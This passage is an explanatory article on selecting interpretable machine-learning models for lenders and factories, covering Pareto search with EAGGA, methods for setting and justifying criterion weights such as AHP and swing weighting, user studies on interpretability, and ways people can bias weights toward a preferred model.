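|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 81% | 74% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 46% | 36% |
| XGBoost | 40% | 31% |
| Elastic net | 30% | 28% |

The rivals never beat the whole set of models that the search found. But each rival produced only one model, and except for the untuned random forest, this was the most accurate version found by tuning. XGBoost typically used nearly every feature and, without constraints, counted as non-monotone throughout, so its result mostly reflects accuracy. In roughly 40% of runs, the search found a simpler model that was at least as accurate as XGBoost.

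Schneider and colleagues also compared EAGGA with a standard search that tuned XGBoost for the same four criteria but could not select features or set constraints directly. EAGGA usually did as well or better, and did worse only on tasks with few features. A factory with data from hundreds of sensors therefore has more to gain from this kind of search than a lender whose data has ten features.

### What a factory and a lender would choose

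One task was to predict high-ozone days from 72 weather features. The search returned 16 models. This table lists four of them and three competing models, with the shares converted into numbers of features and pairs.

| Model | AUC | Features | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |
| Search, most accurate | 0.906 | 31 | 378 | 31 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.902 | 72 | about 20 | 72 |
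| Elastic net | 0.894 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Search, five features | 0.878 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Search, six features | 0.872 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Search, one feature | 0.802 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the features were factory sensors and an engineer would give up 0.002 of AUC for each one removed, the five-feature model would be the best choice. Its AUC is 0.037 lower than XGBoost's, but it needs 67 fewer sensors. The engineer would have no reason to prefer the six-feature model, which is longer and less accurate, just because all its effects are monotone.

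A lender that required monotone effects and didn't mind a long model would choose the elastic net. It is also additive, which makes the reasons in a refusal notice easier to defend. The search found nothing as good for this purpose, since its most accurate fully monotone model had an AUC of 0.874. A lender should therefore add other types of model to the set before choosing.

The measures are shares of the recorded features, but a reader has to understand the actual number. On a task with 308 features, the best models from the search almost matched XGBoost (AUC 0.860 against 0.864) using only 29% of the features, which is still about 89 features and some 5,000 interacting pairs. At Hitachi ABB, 1% of the 3,614 parameters would be 36, while 25% of a bank's 80 columns would be 20. The factory's model would look much sparser by this measure but would take longer to read. The shares work well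 for comparing models of one table, but a weight chosen for one table can't simply be reused for another.

NNM also doesn't measure whether an effect runs in the expected direction. EAGGA sets directions from the data, so a model in which higher income always raises the predicted risk would count as perfectly monotone. Schneider and colleagues say that experts must check the selected features and constraints, and that users can restrict the search to what they already know. A lender should fix the directions it requires before the search starts, which would combine justifiability with the Pareto search.

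The formulas also count every feature equally. A reversal in the effect of missed payments adds as much to NNM as a reversal in a feature that hardly affects the score, though a lender would find the first much harder to explain. In a factory, a sensor that costs thousands to maintain counts the same as one that comes free with the machine. The lender or the factory could use a weighted count instead.

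The grouping of features also rules out some models that lenders already use. If two features are allowed to interact, the search gives both the same monotone setting. Schneider and colleagues do this because, in general, interacting with an unconstrained feature could make a monotone effect non-monotone. XGBoost's built-in constraints hold whatever values the other features take, so a lender can safely let missed payments interact with an unconstrained feature such as the purpose of the loan. Koklev's models allowed such combinations, but EAGGA's search excludes them.

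## Setting and justifying weights for a particular use

A search for the Pareto set leaves a lender or a factory with several models to choose from. The choice depends on how much each property matters, even if no one writes the weights down. Corrente, Greco and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* that people who build combined scores very often set no weights, which amounts to weighting everything equally.

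### Requirements before weights

A team choosing a model should start by writing down who will read it and what that person will do with it. It can then turn legal and safety conditions into requirements and drop every model that fails one. It needs to weigh only the models that remain. Finally, it should check whether other reasonable weights would have led to a different choice.

| | A lender | A factory looking for a fault |
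|---|---|---|
| Reader and task | Loan officers explain refusals to applicants | Engineers decide which machines to inspect |
| Requirements | No banned features; accurate reasons for every refusal; a missed payment never lowers the predicted risk | Predictions clearly better than guessing the average yield; any suggested change stays within a machine's safe limits |
| Criteria to weigh | AUC, number of features, number of joint effects | Length of the list, its stability, prediction error |

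The team should record where each requirement comes from. A lender can relax its own policy on monotone effects for a feature if the direction of that feature's effect turns out to be doubtful, but it cannot relax a legal ban.

Suppose a lender has 20 features and requires a particular direction for eight of them. Model A uses 18 features and breaks none of the required directions. Model B uses five features and breaks two. The lender scores each model by

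score = (1 − w) × share of features unused + w × share of required directions kept

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on directions.

| Model | Share of features unused | Share of directions kept | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/20 = 0.10 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 0.55 |
| B | 15/20 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, B wins by 0.75 to 0.55. B's score is 0.75 for any w, while A's is 0.10 + 0.90w, so A wins only if w is above about 0.72. The lender would have to give directions more than two and a half times the weight of sparsity to avoid choosing a model that might reward people for missing payments. If the eight directions are requirements, the lender rejects B before calculating any score.

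The formula also favors B because it counts a required direction as kept when a model doesn't use the feature at all. Suppose four of B's five features have a required direction and B gets two of those right. The formula counts four more directions as kept only because B doesn't use those features. If the lender counted only features in use, B's share would fall to 0.50, and A would score higher than B once w passed about 0.57.

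Instead of accepting A's 18 features, a lender that rejects B can retrain it with monotone constraints on the two offending features. If the new model keeps all eight directions and still uses five features, it beats A for every w below 1. The score leaves out accuracy, though, so if the new model has an AUC of 0.78 and A has 0.80, the lender has to decide whether removing 13 features is worth losing 0.02 of AUC, or about 0.0015 per feature.

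### A weight means nothing without its range

The same formula gives very different results in a factory with 500 features. A model that uses 50 of them leaves 90% unused, and one that uses 12 leaves 97.6% unused. Going from 50 to 12 makes the engineers' list about a quarter as long but raises the first term by only 0.076, compared with 0.65 for moving from A to B.

With equal weights, shortening the list from 50 features to 12 adds 0.038 to the factory's score. If the engineers expect a direction for ten of the features, each broken expectation lowers the score by 0.05. The list of 50 would therefore score higher than a list of 12 that broke one more expectation, even if the engineers cared far more about having fewer machines to inspect.

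The factory could instead score a list of 50 as 0 and a list of 12 as 1. Under equal weights, the shorter list would then add 0.5 to the score, 13 times as much as before, although nobody's priorities had changed. So a weight of one half is meaningful only if the range each term covers is stated.

The Glasgow Coma Scale, a medical score that Corrente and colleagues discuss, has a similar problem. Doctors rate a patient's eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, then add the ratings. Corrente and colleagues say that this gives the three tests equal importance. A point counts the same in each test, but movement can change the total by five points and eye opening by only three.

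They also distinguish between weights as rates of exchange, used in sums where a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, and weights as relative importance, used in methods that don't allow this. For example, a lender could treat each criterion as a block of votes that goes to the better model, however small its lead. A would then beat B whenever w exceeded 0.5, because the size of B's lead on sparsity would no longer count. A manager who says that directions have 60% of the importance would get A from the vote and B from the sum.

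Stating a weight as a trade-off, such as giving up 0.01 of AUC to cut a list from 50 sensors to 12, makes the range explicit. Another engineer can judge whether that trade-off is reasonable, which is hard to do with a weight of 0.5 alone. A fixed value per sensor is only an approximation, because going from 50 sensors to 12 could save days of inspection, while going from 12 to 10 might save an hour.

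### Ways to obtain weights

One established method, the analytic hierarchy process, asks people to compare criteria in pairs. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, summarise how it works. Each answer is a ratio that states how many times more important one criterion is than another. An engineer investigating a fault might give these answers:

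| | Short list | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Stability | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

The engineer considers a short list four times as important as stability, so the opposite entry has to be 1/4. If M is this matrix, the weights are the column of numbers v that satisfies

M v = λ v

for the largest possible λ, rescaled to add up to 1. With three criteria, there is a shortcut: multiply the entries in each row and take the cube root. This gives 2, 1.14 and 0.44, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.

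The engineer's answers are slightly inconsistent. If a short list is twice as important as accuracy, and accuracy is three times as important as stability, then a short list should be six times as important as stability, but the engineer gave four. The consistency ratio measures this inconsistency. For three criteria, it is (λ − 3) / 2 divided by 0.58, the average of (λ − 3) / 2 for random matrices. Here λ is 3.018 and the ratio is about 0.02, well below the usual limit of 0.1. If the engineer had instead called stability three times as important as accuracy, the ratio would have been about 0.32, and they should have reconsidered their answers.

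A low consistency ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. Bang and colleagues calculate the comparisons from data with a formula, which makes them consistent by design, whatever anyone's priorities are. The method also has people compare criteria without telling them how much the available models differ on each one. An engineer may call a short list of sensors twice as important as accuracy while imagining a cut from 400 sensors to six, when the available models use between 12 and 50.

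When several experts answer, the method takes the geometric mean of their ratios. If one says 2 and another says 8, the combined answer is 4. A factory should look at the separate answers before combining them, since a disagreement that large may mean the experts have different tasks in mind.

Swing weighting takes each criterion's range into account. The engineer imagines a model with the worst available value on every criterion and decides which one they would most like to improve to its best available value. That improvement gets 100 points, and the engineer rates the other improvements relative to it. Dividing each rating by the total of the ratings gives the weights.

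| Criterion | Worst to best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of list | 50 sensors to 12 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Average error in predicted yield | 7.5 points to 6.5 | 70 | 0.35 |
| Share of the list that stays the same on new data | 60% to 80% | 30 | 0.15 |

Each criterion then runs from 0 at its worst value to 1 at its best. The weights apply only to these ranges. If someone adds a model with 200 sensors, the range for the list grows from 38 sensors to 188. Assuming every sensor removed is worth the same, the full improvement should now get 100 × 188 / 38, or about 495 points, which raises its weight to 0.83. If the factory kept the old weight, removing a sensor would count for a fifth as much as before.

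A factory can also infer weights from an engineer's choices between models. If the engineer prefers a model with 12 sensors and an AUC of 0.80 to one with 30 sensors and an AUC of 0.82, removing 18 sensors is worth more than 0.02 of AUC to them, or at least 0.0011 per sensor. If they then keep the 12-sensor model over one with five sensors and an AUC of 0.77, removing those seven sensors is worth less than 0.03, or at most 0.0043 per sensor. The next choice could usefully test a value in between, such as 0.0025.

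Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, automated this kind of questioning. Their program searches for formulas that predict well while showing the user two formulas at a time, and the user clicks on the one they find more interpretable. A small neural network learns from these clicks to score formulas, and the search uses both the scores and accuracy to decide which formulas to develop further. To save the user's time, the program shows the formulas whose scores are least certain. It estimates this uncertainty by scoring each formula ten times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and measuring how much the scores vary.

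The experiments involved 61 participants and two real datasets. The learned scores could differ greatly between users, and people tended to prefer formulas found with these scores to those found with a standard measure of interpretability. But a lender would struggle to defend weights hidden inside a neural network. The network also takes as input only six properties of a formula's form, such as its length and the number of variables. Two formulas that match on all six would get the same score even if higher income lowered the predicted risk in one and raised it in the other.

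An earlier survey by most of the same researchers produced weights that anyone can read. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, gave 334 people eight questions each. Some questions asked for a formula's approximate output, and others asked how it behaved, for example whether it could be negative. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence in them and fitted this equation:

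interpretability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another

Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points, because it adds two symbols and one operation. Changing sin(x) to sin(cos(x)) lowers the score by 8.6 points, although it adds only one symbol. Counting symbols would therefore miss most of what made these formulas hard to understand. The equation explained about 55% of the variation in data left out of the fitting, so much of the difficulty came from something the equation doesn't include.

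These weights describe abstract formulas with features such as nested sines, which most models in factories and banks don't contain, so the method is more useful than the numbers. A plant could give its own operators a similar quiz about wear models and measure how much each sensor or question added to a model lowers their score.

Corrente and colleagues propose using if-then rules instead of weights. The person in charge sorts some examples into classes, and an algorithm finds rules that reproduce the sorting. A lender might sort a dozen models and get the rule "if a model keeps every effect in its required direction and uses at most 12 features, it is at least acceptable". The lender's staff can discuss this rule more easily than a weight of 0.56. But the rules depend on which models the person sorted, and they can leave several models tied in the top class.

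### Experiments on what helps readers

The methods above record people's opinions about what matters, but experiments can test whether a property actually helps. The case for sparsity is strongest when the reader needs to work out what a model will predict.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied two things in their apartment-price experiments: whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two models gave the same rounded predictions on typical apartments, so only the presentation differed. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to one of the four versions or to no model, and the second repeated it with 750 people and lower prices.

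In both experiments, people had more trouble predicting the output of the eight-feature model with visible workings than that of the other versions. They also departed further from its advice and made less accurate estimates when using it. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, but its appearance in both experiments makes chance a less likely explanation. The pattern supports giving sparsity more weight when readers will see the whole model than when they will see only its output.

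These experiments don't support using people's stated trust in short models as a reason to give weight to sparsity. In the first experiment, participants were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. The results are also of little help in choosing between 12 sensors and 50 in a factory, because even the longer model had only eight features.

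Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied decision trees that sort animals into groups such as birds and mammals. Their survey had 98 questions, and 52 of the 69 respondents finished it. All were researchers, staff or students in computing. Respondents used the trees to classify animals, explain what would change a classification, check statements and find unusual cases. They also rated the difficulty of 11 trees with three to 11 leaves. The number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating, so counting leaves works well as a measure of difficulty for small trees.

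But how long people took depended most on how far down the tree they had to read. When they classified animals, deeper answers took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. By this standard, the Rodez spindle tree is a little easier to use than you would expect from its longest rules, because the average recording reaches a leaf after 2.7 questions. However, nearly every recording from the spindle that was about to fail needs four. Piltaver and colleagues suggest weighting the depth of each leaf by how common or important its class is. A plant that did this could look for a tree that identifies failing spindles after fewer questions, even if the tree had an extra leaf.

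The same survey suggests that presentation can matter as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten by an average of 1.92, a coloured diagram to plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Before giving up accuracy for a smaller tree, a plant should therefore try drawing the existing one better and labelling each frequency with its physical cause, if known.

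Users' experience also matters. On the hardest task, finding unusual cases, data-mining experts answered 89% of questions correctly and students 64%, so a bank's model validators may need less sparsity than its loan officers do. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees and call for tests in real fields, including bank loans.

The most direct evidence on expected directions of effect comes from medicine. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, trained a rule-learning program with and without monotone constraints on two medical datasets, one of them on dementia screening. They then asked experts how willing they would be to use the resulting rules. On average, the experts were more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. This supports giving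 weight to monotone effects when a professional has to accept a model before using it. The study doesn't show that the experts would have made better decisions, and loan officers may react differently, especially if they have no say in which model the bank uses.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports experiments comparing heat maps of joint effects with an alternative that gives one feature several curves, each with a stated condition. In a model of bike rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another for days off.

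In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They got 54% right with the conditional curves and 34% with the heat maps. The gap was wider among the 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert, who scored 65% and 31%. The study did not balance the order of the two versions, which may have affected the scores. Still, nearly half the answers were wrong even with the conditional curves, so a lender should hesitate to treat a model with many heat maps as readable just because every term has a plot.

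The heat maps also make it hard to check the direction of an effect. In the bike model that used them, the predicted number of rentals fell every hour from 6 to 11 p.m. on 97% of working days and 78% of days off. No single plot shows this, so the researchers had to calculate it for every row of the data. A lender that relies on reviewers to spot reversed effects by eye therefore has a reason to give additivity extra weight.

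If readers differ enough, a single set of weights may suit nobody. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested this with 108 people who had management experience. The researchers built 92 similarly accurate additive models of bike rentals, which differed in which features they left out, how many pairs of features they included, how detailed the curves were and which effects had to be monotone. Participants rated how well models helped them find business insights. A program used these ratings to choose a final model for 53 participants, and the other 55 got one at random.

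The 53 people ended up with 44 different models. Rosenberger and colleagues take this as evidence of distinct individual needs, but the number alone is weak evidence, because 53 people each picking one of 92 models at random would end up with about 40 different ones on average. Each person's ratings were also more consistent than coin tosses would have been, which is better evidence of distinct needs.

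Personalisation made no significant difference to how well people used the models. Their insights scored an average of 1.82 out of 6 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one, and both groups rated their models as equally useful. The models had at most five features, though, so there was little complexity to remove. A lender with a similarly small table has no strong reason to spend months perfecting its weights, but the result may not hold for a factory with hundreds of sensors.

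In two experiments with users, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, found that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability was much less gradual than the usual diagrams suggest, and that it varied with the situation, including the complexity of the data. This is a reason to check a trade-off estimated on one dataset before applying it to another.

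### Published weights for particular fields

Some researchers publish weights for whole fields. Islam, Jahin and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing the Transparency of Explainable AI*, asked experts to weight five qualities of post-hoc explanations. These are three of the five sets of weights:

| Quality of the explanation | Healthcare | Agriculture | Security |
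|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: the parts it marks really affect the prediction | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Interpretability: it marks a compact, distinct area | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Robustness: small changes to the image leave it the same | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Fairness: it is similar for different groups | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Completeness: the marked parts are enough for the prediction | 25% | 25% | 20% |

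The weights apply to explanations of image classifiers for detecting tumours in brain scans, disease on potato leaves and banned items in luggage X-rays. "Interpretability" here refers to the shape of a highlighted area, so a bank can't use its 30% weight for sparsity or monotone effects.

Islam and colleagues multiply each of the experts' weights by a second weight that is larger when the methods under comparison differ more on that quality, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Like the variance-based weights that Margot and Luta tried, the second weight reflects spread instead of importance. Suppose a lender used it to compare model A with the retrained version of B. Their AUCs are 0.80 and 0.78, and their shares of unused features are 0.10 and 0.75. Because the AUCs are almost equal in relative terms, accuracy would get less than 0.1% of the weight and sparsity the rest, even though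 a difference of 0.02 in AUC can matter a great deal to a lender.

The evidence for these weights is limited. Rankings that used them matched the experts' own rankings of five explanation methods, but equal weights did just as well in three of the five fields. The researchers' own method, one of the five, came first in agriculture and security but not in the other three fields. Islam and colleagues attribute this to a strong weight on fidelity in those three fields. That explanation doesn't fit the experts' weights, since the experts gave fidelity 25% in both healthcare, where the method did not come first, and security, where it did.

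Neither Islam and colleagues nor the researchers who ran experiments on readers validated a set of weights for manufacturing or lending. A company in either industry should treat published weights as a starting point for discussion, and could then test its own weights on past cases. A manufacturer might take an old fault with a known cause, give engineers the lists that several models produce for it, and see whether the higher-scoring models help them find the cause faster. A lender could check whether loan officers explain refusals more accurately with the models it scores higher.

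### Choosing weights to favour a model

People can adjust weights until their preferred model wins. Someone who likes model A could set w at 0.75, which gives A 0.775 and B 0.75. Someone who likes B could set it at 0.70, which lowers A to 0.73, below B. Both could say they had strongly emphasized required directions, and an outsider could not tell who had chosen the weight to make their model win.

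One safeguard is to fix the weights before anyone sees the results, preferably with someone other than the model's developers setting them. This conflicts with swing weighting, which requires the best and worst values among the models. The team can avoid the conflict by basing the ranges on values it would consider using, such as 5 to 20 features, instead of on the trained models' results. Fixed ranges also prevent anyone from changing the ranking of two models by adding a poor third one.

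Fixing the weights still leaves room for manipulation. Changing how the lender counted directions for unused features moved the point at which A wins from 0.72 to 0.57. Someone who can't change the weight could get the same result by arguing for a different measure. The advance record therefore has to include the formulas, the requirements, and a rule for which models the team will consider.

The other common reply is to test whether the choice stays the same under different weights. Islam and colleagues changed the experts' weights at random 500 times at each of three levels and compared the new rankings with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With the largest changes, the average tau was 1.00 in agriculture and 0.88 in healthcare, where the leading methods were closer together. But an average over whole rankings doesn't show how often the top-ranked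 method changed, which is what a lender most needs to know.

Testing a weight with small random changes can also make a biased choice look safe. If A's supporter sets w at 0.90, varying it by 0.05 will never bring it down to 0.72, where the winner changes, so A will win every time. It is better to report that threshold and compare it with the weights that people in different jobs would choose. If loan officers, validators and risk managers all put w between 0.50 and 0.65, B wins even if they don't agree on an exact figure. If their answers run from 0.60 to 0.80, the winner depends on whose weight is used, and the lender should say who decided and why.

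Trying every weight can still miss a sensible option. Suppose the lender treats directions as a preference instead of a requirement and considers model C, which uses 12 features and breaks one direction. Its score is 0.40 + 0.475w. B scores higher than C when w is below about 0.72, and A scores higher when w is above that, so C never has the highest score. Yet neither A nor B is better than C on both criteria, and a manager could reasonably prefer C as a compromise. A weighted sum can't represent that preference, so the team should review the lower-scoring models before accepting the winner.
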